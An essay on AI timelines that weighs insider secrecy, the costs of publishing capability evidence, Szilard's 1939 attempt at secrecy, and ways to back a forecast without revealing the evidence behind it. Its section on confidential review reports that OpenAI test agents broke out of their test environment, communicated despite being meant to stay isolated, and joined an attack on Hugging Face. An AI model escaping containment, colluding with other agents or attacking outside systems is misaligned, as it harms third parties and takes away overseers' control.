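One defender of short timelines compared listening to AI companies with asking carmakers how fast cars will be in five years. A critic replied that he would rather ask the carmakers' engineers, preferably off the record. Engineers speaking off the record would have less incentive to promote their company, though they often own shares too.

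Some insiders have risked their own money to speak freely. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, and those who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. After the report, OpenAI released former employees from the promise and said it would not take back their equity.

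Kokotajlo's refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere but much weaker evidence that his timeline is right, because a person can give up a fortune for a mistaken belief. People who call for a slower pace while staying at the companies give up less. In September 2026 Amodei argued that companies should advance their models more slowly, but Zvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. An agreement that slowed everyone would let Anthropic keep its position.

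Legal limits and company reviews also distort what reaches the public. A former employee who had promised not to criticise OpenAI could still say that its next model is astonishing, but might not be free to say that it is disappointing. Transformer describes OpenAI's policy, communications and legal staff checking researchers' papers for unflattering implications. A former OpenAI researcher said there was "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for discussing its downsides. Outsiders who hear mostly good news from a company should therefore allow for bad news that employees couldn't share.

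### Jack Clark on acting too early

In March 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 405* that he was increasingly worried that powerful AI might arrive towards the end of 2026 or in 2027 (Clark, 2025). He also discussed how to act on a short timeline that might be wrong. He had previously recommended mostly policies that would be useful whenever powerful AI came, such as independent testing of AI, better monitoring of its economic effects, and investment in chip factories and electricity. He thought these would almost certainly be insufficient if it came that soon.

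The stronger measures he considered would be damaging mistakes if AGI is still far off. Security strict enough to stop spies would make working at the companies miserable and slow their work. Mandatory testing before release would have the same effects and could also provoke a political backlash. Loud warnings about a specific misuse could make policymakers stop listening if the misuse never happened, or could give someone the idea.

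Whether such a measure is worthwhile depends on the probability. If it does B units of good when powerful AI comes soon and C units of harm when it doesn't, it is worthwhile when the chance of early arrival is greater than

C ÷ (B + C)

If a measure does 8 units of good when the timeline is right and 2 units of harm when it is wrong, a 20% chance that the timeline is right is enough to justify it. The chance would have to be 80% if the numbers were reversed. Clark did not give a probability, so readers can't tell which measures his timeline would justify.

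One critic took the note to mean that Clark opposed regulation because it would slow technology. Others replied that he was asking whether to take costly measures more seriously, and their reading fits the text better. In June 2026 Amodei called a similar set of cautious policies "not enough".

A co-founder of Anthropic wrote the note. He presumably had better access to private evidence than almost anyone, and he still wrote that short timelines "might be right". If the company had had decisive evidence in early 2025, he would probably have sounded more certain, unless he was hiding it. People who defer to insiders should therefore not be more confident than the insiders are.

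### Kokotajlo's case against building AGI in secret

Insiders' advantage could grow once a company has AGI. In his April 2025 essay, Kokotajlo expected that by default the first company to build AGI would keep it secret for some months, because its leaders would fear public backlash, faster competition and a government shutdown. Meanwhile, the company would use the AGI to automate its research. If that research ran at five times the normal pace for six months, outsiders would fall behind by two and a half years of ordinary progress.

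Kokotajlo's objection is mainly about safety and power. Only a few dozen people would be working out whether the AI could be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. He thinks they would probably believe the AI was under control when it was not. If they did control it, they could use it to seize power.

He used to think openness would make matters worse by starting a race. By 2025 he thought rivals were already moving nearly as fast as they could, and that China would discover the secret anyway. He compares this secrecy to the Manhattan Project, which hid the atomic bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. One reader asked whether openness might still help other American companies, which presumably spy on one another less effectively than the Soviets did.

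Kokotajlo proposes that AI companies keep a model and its code private but make its abilities public. Once a company's AI passed certain benchmark scores, the company would publish its best internal results on all the abilities of interest. It would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models it was using internally, publish its argument that those models were safe, and let employees criticise that argument without prior approval. He accepts that some dangerous people would learn things sooner, but thinks it would be worth it to have up to a thousand times as much brainpower examining the safety argument.

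So far companies have been less secretive than Kokotajlo feared about what their unreleased models can do. OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof while the model was still unreleased, and Anthropic publishes estimates of how much research Claude leads. But the companies choose which results to announce and when. His rule would require them to publish disappointing scores too, and would let employees say publicly when they think the company is wrong.

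## Whether publishing the reasons brings AGI nearer

Kokotajlo wants AI companies to publish what their models can do. People who withhold evidence for safety reasons fear that publishing it would help someone build AGI sooner. How much sooner depends on what they publish. Engineers could try out a new training method, but from a test score they would mostly learn how good a model already is. They couldn't build anything from the bare statement that AGI is near, though it might persuade somebody to invest.

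### The expected speed-up from one idea

For a technical idea, a rough estimate takes one line:

expected speed-up = chance the idea is right × months saved if it is × chance that no well-funded laboratory already has it

Suppose a researcher outside the companies has an idea for giving language models a better memory. With invented values of 5%, 6 months and 20%, the result is

0.05 × 6 × 0.2 = 0.06 months

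or about two days. This averages two very different outcomes: a 99% chance that publishing changes nothing and a 1% chance that AGI arrives six months sooner.

Doubling any of the inputs doubles the result, but some have more room to rise than others.

| Change to the invented values | Expected speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2 days |
| No laboratory has the idea | 9 days |
| The idea would save three years | 11 days |
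| The idea is 95% likely to be right | 5 weeks |
| All three changes together | Almost 3 years |

The chance that an idea is right has the most effect on the estimate of how much sooner publishing it would bring AGI. Most untested ideas are wrong, but a successful experiment can raise a low chance almost to certainty, so an idea becomes much more dangerous to publish once someone has shown that it works. Overconfidence also raises the estimate, so a researcher who feels sure of an untested idea will calculate five weeks where a sceptical colleague calculates two days.

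The LessWrong user who evaluates language models for a living, and who kept quiet about a possible breakthrough, believed that several research groups were working on it, including at least one at a leading company. If they were, the idea is more likely to be right, but a laboratory is also more likely to have it already.

If a hundred people each published an idea expected to bring AGI two days nearer, the expected total would be six months, though the true total would be smaller because some of the ideas would overlap. This supports general rules like Conjecture's and MIRI's better than it supports one person's silence about one idea.

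### How long an idea stays exclusive

Publishing an idea saves at most the time other people would have needed to find it themselves, which for some ideas is very little. Paul Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, gives the example of chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Several people came up with it independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and OpenAI's staff had discussed it before they trained the model. It did not spread widely at first, partly because few people had access to GPT-3 and the method didn't yet work very well. A famous paper on it in 2020 would probably have saved little time, because the method needed better models.

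Companies have also matched each other's methods quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before answering, without publishing the details of its training. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls the first really capable open reasoning model. An open model had taken more than a year to match GPT-4. OpenAI's announcement may have helped DeepSeek by showing that the approach worked, but DeepSeek may already have been far along in developing its own model.

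In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI (2026) measured how far models with downloadable weights trail the world's leading model. For each day from January to late May 2026, they took the best open model and found the last date on which the leading model had not been clearly better. The gap averaged four months, up from three between 2023 and October 2025. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used a different index and found that one open model had matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months.

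The true gap is probably longer than four months. Edwards and Emberson counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of their resampled results. When they required its best estimate to be higher, the gap grew to six months. Developers of open models may also tune them to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months. If a company also has its model for three months before releasing it, open models trail the company's internal model by seven to eleven months.

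But these figures measure how quickly abilities spread, and ideas can spread faster or slower. Developers can match a model by using another method, or by training on its answers (distillation), without learning how its maker built it. The maker can therefore lose its lead while its method is still secret. An idea can also get out early and remain unused because the people who hear it lack the chips.

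AI Impacts suggests that researchers at the leading companies are publishing less and less, so outsiders have to guess more about what those companies know. Someone deciding whether to publish an idea therefore has little basis for choosing the 20% in the formula. The estimate is less sensitive to how fast ideas spread. Even if companies would have needed a full year to find the researcher's memory idea, the expected speed-up would be only about four days.

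### Measurements of what models can do

Christiano wrote his essay at the request of ARC Evals, the team that later became METR. He wanted the team to share more of its test results, tasks, and descriptions of what AI agents did well and badly. He also supported sharing small improvements to the agents where these were hard to separate from the results.

Christiano thinks better measurements make AI safer because developers who underestimate a model will take too few precautions, and because governments respond mainly to evidence of dangerous abilities. He guesses that realistically improving people's understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. Measurements could also speed up AI, by persuading companies to invest more or by showing researchers which weaknesses to fix. His "wild guess" is that the benefits are five to ten times as large as the harm from this speedup.

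He thinks publishing the reasons would do little to bring AGI nearer, because people who build language models already have a good sense of what the models can do, and published results mostly inform everyone else. Companies were also pushing so hard in 2023 that shortages of chips and trained staff were starting to limit them, and more enthusiasm would not remove those shortages.

Christiano also argues that faster progress now partly comes at the expense of later progress, because researchers use up the easy improvements sooner. He guesses that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would give back half a day later, though he finds anything from zero to 0.9 days reasonable. He thinks a later day is worth about twice as much, since safety researchers will have more powerful systems to study. The value of the exchange, measured in present days, is

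days given back × value of a later day − 1

Christiano's guesses give 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so the speed-up does neither good nor harm. The net gain would be 0.8 days if 0.9 days were given back, and a full day would be lost if none were. He therefore describes himself as ambivalent about speeding up agents.

His half-day estimate can't apply to AI research as a whole because, as he points out in a footnote, speeding up everything by one day brings AGI exactly one day closer. A speedup in one field is partly offset when companies have neglected that field, because they will spend more on it later anyway. That was a reasonable description of agents in 2023, but companies have since put a lot of money and effort into them, so the half-day estimate probably overstates the offset now.

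One commenter disputed Christiano's suggestion that progress in agents was good for safety. Christiano had reasoned that an agent that works through steps people can read is easier to supervise than one large model. The commenter expected companies to rely more on reinforcement learning over whole tasks, which doesn't specifically reward readable steps. Companies have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning. Christiano replied that people could reject his view of agents and still support sharing measurements, which seems right.

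A more damaging objection is that publishing a measurement can't reduce the risk by much if governments and companies would not act on it. One critic of testing for dangerous abilities argued that nobody has a workable plan for what to do once the tests find them, and preferred to work on hard limits straight away.

Others expect a larger speed-up from publishing than Christiano does. A reader of Kokotajlo's proposal for openness thought that publishing internal results and giving outsiders access to models would point rivals towards the right research, help them raise very large sums and let them distil the models. The reader suspected that the disagreement came down to the size of this speed-up. Kokotajlo's plan would reveal much more than a chart of time horizons, because rivals can train their own models on a model's answers but not on its score.

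A measurement that identifies a specific weakness is probably more useful to companies than an overall score. METR's finding that models could not design useful evaluations gives a company a problem to work on. But the company can run similar tests itself, and its staff have probably noticed the problem already.

### Telling people that AGI is near

On the EA Forum, someone asked why people worried about AI were trying to convince the public that timelines are short. The questioner argued that investors who believed this, but didn't think AGI was dangerous, would rush to fund AI companies and shorten timelines further. The questioner added that if the prediction proved wrong, people might not listen to the next one.

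A researcher who had shared this worry before publishing a paper replied that it had mostly not come true. In the researcher's experience, almost everyone who sincerely expects AGI soon is frightened by it. Those who say they expect it but aren't frightened usually mean that AI companies' revenue will grow a hundredfold. Venture capitalists who believe that tend to back start-ups that build products on existing models, because most of their funds are too small to invest in the leading companies. The researcher also saw no jump in the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia when the paper came out.

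The share price is weak evidence because it moves for many reasons, which could easily hide the effect of one paper. The researcher also conceded that the people who got in touch were probably not typical. A better reason to doubt that publishing brings AGI nearer is that investors already hear about short timelines from the companies. If an independent forecast drew another $500 million into AI, that would be less than 1% of the $56 billion or more that Anthropic sought in its share sale.

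A warning might do more harm by inspiring someone to start an AI company. The model evaluator on LessWrong noted that OpenAI's founders set out to prevent people from losing control of AI, and that OpenAI has arguably done more than any other organisation to bring about that loss of control. The risk of inspiring a new company was probably greatest when few people took AGI seriously. A new company would now have many competitors, so one more public forecast is unlikely to change when AGI arrives by much.

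### Szilard's attempt at secrecy in 1939

A group of physicists once tried to withhold results for much the same reason. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled the Nazis, had the idea in 1933 that neutrons could cause a chain reaction, in which each reaction releases neutrons that set off more reactions. In January 1939 he learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. He wanted to ask Enrico Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot in Paris, the two physicists most likely to see what this meant, to help keep any further results from Germany.

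Szilard then spent a week or more in bed with a fever, as he recalls in *The Intellectual Migration*. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer meanwhile each thought of a uranium chain reaction independently, all within about a week. In the six years before that, only Szilard and one Soviet physicist had thought of a neutron chain reaction. Once the splitting of uranium was public, the idea of a chain reaction was too obvious to keep secret, but physicists could still hide whether uranium released enough neutrons to make it work.

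Fermi's first response to Szilard was "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi answered that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard wrote to Joliot on 2 February, promising to cable if American physicists decided to hold back their results. No cable came for weeks, and in March Joliot's team published the finding that uranium releases neutrons when it splits. Szilard and Fermi had found the same thing but had asked their journal to delay printing.

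On 31 March Szilard and Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would go on sending papers to journals, so nobody would lose credit for being first, but the journals would delay printing. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr went along with it despite doubting that it would work.

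Joliot called the proposal very reasonable but too late, and two days later he decided to publish. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs his reasons from private papers and interviews. Joliot believed in open science and could hardly imagine that everyone would keep to a pact promoted, as far as he knew, by two refugees. If others published first, he might lose the funding he needed to develop nuclear power. He had also seen a news report that wrongly suggested the Americans had already announced his team's discovery. Joliot's letters with Szilard show that Joliot accepted an agreement in principle, provided that every laboratory able to work on the question joined.

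A mistake also helped to end the secrecy in New York. Szilard had told a physicist in Illinois about the unpublished results in confidence. When Rabi found that the physicist knew them, he wrongly concluded that they had leaked, and the head of Fermi's department then decided to publish everything.

On 22 April Joliot's team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split nucleus, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Germany and Britain alerted their governments, and both began official research. Joliot had won the credit for his team, but he had also helped start a nuclear programme in Germany, which invaded France a year later. Szilard had delayed publication by only a few weeks, since his own group's papers came out on 15 April.

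Szilard had more success in 1940, when Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. This made graphite, a form of carbon, suitable for building a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but the head of department sided with Szilard. German scientists later measured carbon themselves, probably with impure graphite, and wrongly concluded that it would not work. They switched to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough. Fermi's figure could have shown them their mistake, but it could also have helped the British, who were neglecting carbon too.

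Katja Grace studied the episode for MIRI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project on average, but may have made little difference because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Szilard had far fewer people to persuade. Only a few laboratories could do the key experiment, and one editor handled nearly all the important American physics papers. By the summer of 1940, a small committee could stop American journals from publishing sensitive work on uranium. Thousands of people now work on AI, and any of them can post an idea online.

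Physicists could also check whether their secrets were true. Once Szilard and his colleague Walter Zinn had the equipment, they needed one afternoon to see the neutrons. A private reason for expecting AGI soon is usually an untested idea, so the expected speed-up from publishing it is small. The closest equivalent to Fermi's carbon figure would be a training method that a company has already shown to work.

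The aims differ too. Szilard wanted to slow down Germany while his allies carried on, which meant he could offer other laboratories all the results in return for their silence. People who fear AGI itself want to slow down every company, so they can't share their ideas even with friendly laboratories, which might use them. The war also made physicists accept restrictions they would normally have refused. Weart quotes the American physicist Ernest Lawrence, who wrote in 1940 that he would have opposed the censorship plan six months earlier, but now felt that the country was more or less at war.

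Szilard was willing to tell some people. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that nuclear weapons were feasible, and Szilard attached a four-page memorandum. Roosevelt set up a committee, but it achieved little, and Grace found no sign that it caused the later acceleration of American work. Ord attributes that acceleration to detailed British results. The committee's head had filed the British report away, and his scientists didn't see it until a physicist from the British programme flew over to find out why nobody had replied.

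## Ways to support a forecast without revealing the evidence

Szilard put his reasons in a memorandum for the president while trying to keep them out of the journals. People with private reasons for a short timeline can also share them with a few others, and can give the public some evidence without revealing those reasons.

The easiest method is to state what share of the forecast rests on private reasons, as a commenter on Taylor's essay suggested. The commenter also wanted forecasters to publish the rest of their reasoning, such as base rates.

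Suppose a forecaster gives AGI within five years a 25% chance on public evidence and 50% overall. The odds have gone from 1:3 to 1:1, so the forecaster is claiming a likelihood ratio of 3 for the private reasons. Readers can use that figure even if they disagree about the public evidence. A reader whose own forecast is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, would move to 3 to 9, or 25%, by accepting the private part in full. If the reader sees a one-in-three chance that the private reasons are as good as claimed, and thinks they are otherwise worthless, the forecast becomes

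1/3 × 25% + 2/3 × 10% = 15%

A reader who heard only "50%" could not do this calculation.

Giving one forecast with the private evidence and one without it is also clearer than stating the share that the private evidence contributed. If this forecaster started from a base rate of 10%, they could fairly describe that share as half (25 of the final 50 percentage points) or five-eighths (25 of the 40 points gained since the start).

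Neither figure is evidence that the private reasons are good. A forecaster can also game the split by claiming 45% on public evidence, which leaves readers little to discount. Readers can catch this only if the forecaster publishes the public argument. Honest forecasters may also get the split wrong, because someone who has seen a promising experiment can't easily read METR's chart as if they hadn't.

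Another participant in the same discussion worried that readers can mistake a partial argument for the whole one. If someone has five reasons and can safely state only three, critics may refute those three and think they have dealt with all of them.

### Demonstrations and comparable work

In 2022, the LessWrong participant who saw almost no chance that any one researcher's secrets could produce AGI also listed three ways for such a researcher to give outsiders better evidence. The researcher can demonstrate the capability, have a third party assess the idea in confidence, or do public work that is impressive in the same way the secret is supposed to be.

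Quanta Magazine's *How Do You Prove a Secret?* uses a maze to illustrate demonstration. You can show a friend that you know the way through, without revealing it, by walking through while the friend isn't watching. You have to finish within a time limit, because anyone could eventually get out by trial and error.

An AI demonstration needs similar precautions. The sceptic should choose the tasks, and choose them late, so that the researcher can't pick the few that the system happens to solve. The sceptic also has to make sure that people aren't secretly doing the work. The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad met the first requirement because its problems were new. OpenAI could use it to show what its model could do while keeping the training method secret.

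A demonstration shows that an ability exists, but not how close that ability is to AGI. It can also alert rivals that a method works, as OpenAI's o1-preview may have done for DeepSeek. And it requires a working system, which someone with an untested idea about memory doesn't have.

Computer scientists have a stricter version called a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that the prover knows a secret without revealing anything about it. It works for puzzles whose solutions a computer can check, such as colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points match. *Transferring credence without transferring evidence*, a question on LessWrong, asks whether this could work for ordinary evidence, such as when someone wants to prove that the Moon exists without showing their photograph of it. But nobody knows how to write a program that decides whether a picture should make someone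 more confident that the Moon exists, or whether an idea makes AGI likely by 2029. A zero-knowledge proof could at most support a narrower claim, such as that the forecaster has a valid proof of a particular theorem.

Public work of comparable quality is evidence about the researcher. The participant who proposed something like tenure for secret research thought Yudkowsky had earned it by publishing enough insight into AI safety. But good public work may not resemble the secret work closely enough. Herbert Simon's public achievements were about as impressive as anyone's in AI, but his twenty-year forecast failed. For a claim about timelines, the most relevant public work is probably a record of forecasting AI correctly.

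### Hash commitments

A forecaster can use a hash function to build such a record without publishing the predictions in advance. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters, 64 of them in the case of SHA-256, a common one. The same text always gives the same string, and changing even one comma gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the text, or to find two texts that share a string.

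To commit to a prediction, the forecaster takes these steps:

1. Write down the prediction and the reasons for it.
2. Add a long string of random characters to the end.
3. Run the whole text through the hash function.
4. Publish the resulting string somewhere that records the date and doesn't allow later edits.
5. When it is safe, publish the original text, including the random characters.

Anyone can then hash the text and check that the result matches the string from step 4. The random characters prevent guessing. Without them, a reader who suspected that the text was "AGI will arrive in [year]" could hash that sentence for every year of the century and see which one matched.

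A match proves that the text existed by the date of publication, but not that it is true. Until the forecaster reveals the text, the string is no better evidence than an unexplained claim. The forecaster could also commit to many texts and reveal only the best one. Five yes-or-no predictions have 32 possible combinations of answers, so someone who publishes a string for each is certain to have one perfect set. A reader who sees only that set would think the forecaster had a 1 in 32 chance of doing so well by luck.

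One defence is to number the commitments, keep them in one place, and promise to reveal all of them by a fixed date. Readers can then count any missing text as a failure. A forecaster could still post other commitments under false names, and a reason might still be dangerous to reveal when the date arrives. The forecaster can reduce the second problem by committing to the predictions and the dangerous reasons in separate texts and promising to reveal only the predictions.

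The model evaluator on LessWrong, who recorded predictions in private, could have published a string like this at almost no risk. Readers could have checked the predictions later, though not at first.

### Dated predictions

Predictions that are safe to publish give readers something to check sooner than the AGI forecast itself. Such a prediction tests a private reason only if the reason, when true, makes the predicted outcome more or less likely. Suppose a researcher says that AI has an 80% chance of passing a certain test by the end of 2027 if their private idea is right, and a reader puts the chance at 40% if it is wrong. The reader starts with a 20% chance that the idea is right. A pass is twice as likely if the idea is right, so it raises that chance to 33%. A failure is one third as likely if the idea is right (20% versus 60%), so it lowers the chance to about 8%.

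The researcher can game the test by predicting things that would happen anyway, or by making it so vague that they can decide afterwards what counts as passing. But a very specific test gives readers a hint about the secret.

Researchers should also say in advance what would make them less confident in short timelines, and by how much. "I will cut my chance of AGI by 2030 from 50% to 20% if no model passes this test by the end of 2027" is more useful than "I will reconsider if progress slows," which commits the researcher to very little. A full probability distribution already includes one specific commitment, because it determines how the forecast should change if time passes and nothing else happens. In Halstead's case, reaching January 2030 without an Automated Coder would move the median to 2035. Someone who gave only a median could postpone it by a year every year without breaking any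 commitment.

Sceptics can also make dated predictions. The 2025 EA Forum post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* makes one in its title. In the comments, a reader offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines or their supposed implications.

### Why the sceptic pays first

A bet makes it costly to state a belief one doesn't hold. But an ordinary bet pays out at the end, which is no use to someone who expects AI to kill everyone, and someone who expects AGI to make the world enormously rich may not care much about a few hundred dollars by then. The sceptic therefore has to pay the believer in advance, and the believer repays a larger sum if the predicted event doesn't happen.

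The economist Bryan Caplan made a bet like this with Yudkowsky in 2017, and published the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Caplan paid $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface then. If either man dies first, his heirs can take over his side of the bet.

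Receiving $100 and promising to repay $200 may look like a claim that the world has at least a 50% chance of ending. But Yudkowsky has the money for 13 years. If he can earn a yearly return of r above inflation, he breaks even when the chance of the world ending is

1 − (1 + r)¹³ ÷ 2

| Yearly return above inflation | Chance of the world ending at which Yudkowsky breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
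| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

Invested at 5.5%, $100 doubles in 13 years without any bet. Caplan says he sees the bet mainly as a wager that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%. Someone who could otherwise borrow only at a higher rate should accept these terms whatever they believe about AI, because the bet is a cheaper loan.

The bet is therefore weak evidence of how confident Yudkowsky was, and $100 is a small sum to risk. He also made the bet, at least half in jest, to save the world by exploiting Caplan's perfect betting record, and he required Caplan to announce this.

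In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan reports paying $250 to Greg Colburn, who will owe him $500, again adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. Colburn has less time before repayment, so his loan is more expensive and accepting it shows more confidence. Over seven years, for example, the implied interest would be about 10% a year.

Both of these bets are about extinction, so someone who expects AGI in 2028 and thinks it will go well should refuse them. A bet on AGI itself would need an arbiter and a definition that both sides accept. Caplan and Holden Karnofsky avoided defining AGI by betting on whether AI would bring extraordinary economic growth. Karnofsky thinks his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period, according to *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Even measuring growth requires some judgement, and Caplan promised to try to count output that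 official statistics might miss, such as things AIs build in outer space.

Public registries for bets can make these arrangements easier to find, but they may not offer suitable odds. Gwern notes in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* that the Long Bets site allows only even odds. If a believer gives AGI by 2030 a 40% chance and a sceptic gives it 10%, neither would bet at even odds that AGI will arrive by then. Both would expect to gain if the sceptic risked $3 against the believer's $1, leaving aside the problem of who pays first.

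In Econlib's *The most profound way I changed my mind* (2016), Caplan writes that "people who don't bet are knaves". A reader replied that a very cautious person may refuse even excellent odds because losing would hurt more than winning would help. A believer in short timelines may also have no spare money, or may doubt that they could pay if they lost. Refusing one bet is therefore weak evidence, but readers have more reason to doubt someone who refuses every bet, at any stake.

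Bets also can't show that a sincere person is right. A reply to *Transferring credence without transferring evidence* points out that costly signals help a listener who suspects a lie, but not one who suspects poor reasoning. Another reply suggests speaking under oath, which has the same limitation. Taylor mostly suspected motivated reasoning, and a sincere but biased researcher would still accept a bet. Somebody else has to see the reasoning to find out whether it is any good.

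### Confidential review of OpenAI's agents

A participant in the discussion of Taylor's essay proposed a simple version of confidential review. Alice has information she considers too dangerous to publish, and Bob doubts her. She shows it to Carol, whom they both trust, and Carol tells Bob what she thinks of it. The participant was answering the objection that demanding disclosure punishes honest researchers for knowing something dangerous. The participant thought a researcher who won't find someone like Carol, or even offer an abstract argument or a historical parallel, deserves some loss of reputation.

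METR has played Carol's part for AI companies. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to examine what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

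The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days. OpenAI had planned two, but invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data. They thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in the agents' plan until the third visit, when they learned it was an agent's name. They read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, mostly with the help of AI, because the transcripts were too long for three people to read on their own.

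OpenAI set the dates the investigators could study and could redact anything that wasn't public. It limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private report had used more than a hundred. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that they couldn't otherwise disclose, and they wrote that it had not. Someone reviewing a private argument about timelines could make the same kind of statement, which would tell readers whether anything important was missing without revealing what it was.

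METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. Wijk and colleagues admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their conclusions.

Critics in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* thought the review's terms were too restrictive. One wrote that no other industry would call such a review independent, since OpenAI could decline to invite METR next time. Another complained that the investigators could not run the model responsible for most of the activity, and had analysed the incident with a model that was involved in it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as a research prototype that was never meant for release, and the company had blocked even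 its own researchers from using it.

These limits are serious, but the report still contained a lot that was embarrassing to OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the report's length as 91 pages, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own report, released the same day. Readers learned much more than they would have from the company alone.

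### Evaluators who stay inside

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who stays for months can compare what staff say with what happens later, and is more likely to find failures that prepared documents would leave out.

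METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic came much closer to this than its six days at OpenAI. The Anthropic work probably began before Amodei made the pledge, because Lifland and colleagues were already responding to the results on 10 November. It is therefore better evidence of what long access can achieve than of whether the companies are keeping their promises.

It also shows that confidential review can change timelines. Several forecasters moved their dates earlier after METR's report, despite Anthropic's redactions. They relied on METR's judgement much as Bob relies on Carol's. Readers who suspect that METR is too close to the companies, or shares their expectations, have good reason to move their own dates less.

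Secrets can also leak from reviewers. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models through a researcher's badly secured application and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. In May, while other attackers were probing its systems, METR accidentally left open a route to unpublished evaluation data, including some sensitive results from AI models. An independent security researcher reported the flaw.

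METR believes nobody stole sensitive information in either incident, and it has since strengthened its security. It puts information about how companies design and train their models in its most sensitive category. An idea that could bring AGI closer would presumably belong there too, and the person who had it would have to weigh the value of a review against the chance of a leak.

### Whether a reviewer could judge a timeline argument

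Wijk and colleagues had messages and transcripts from past events. A private argument about timelines concerns the future, so a reviewer could confirm parts of it but not the conclusion. If the argument rests on an experiment, the reviewer can check that the experiment took place, look for failed attempts and perhaps repeat it. The reviewer can also search for earlier work on the idea and for obvious mistakes. The reviewer could still only offer an opinion on whether the idea removes the last large obstacle to AGI.

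That opinion could still be useful if the reviewers recorded their forecasts before and after seeing the argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three reviewers give AGI within five years a 10%, 20% and 30% chance beforehand, and 12%, 30% and 35% afterwards. These forecasts imply likelihood ratios of about 1.2, 1.7 and 1.3, with a geometric mean of about 1.4. A reader who started at 25% and trusted the reviewers enough to apply that mean would move to about 32%. The reviewers would reveal how strong they found the argument without revealing anything about how to build AGI.

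The owner of the idea could abuse this method by showing the idea to several reviewers and naming only one who was impressed, while the others remain bound by confidentiality. If each of five reviewers has an independent 20% chance of being impressed by a worthless idea, the chance that at least one is impressed is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. To prevent this, the owner and a sceptic could choose the reviewers together, announce their names before the reviewers see anything, and agree that all of them will publish their numbers.

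Suitable reviewers would be hard to find. They need to know enough about building AI to spot a flaw, but people with that knowledge often work for the companies the owner wants to keep the idea from. Independent researchers may share too many sources with the forecasters they check. Cotra and Greenblatt, two of the three people who investigated OpenAI's agents, are also among those other forecasters follow on timelines, so readers could easily count their approval more than once.

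Unlike an AI company, a person posting an idea on a forum can't offer reviewers staff time, data or free use of AI models, and reviewers would have to choose which of many such people to hear out. A small panel could start by asking each of them for a dated prediction and a hash commitment, which take little effort to provide, and then examine only the ideas of those whose early predictions came true.
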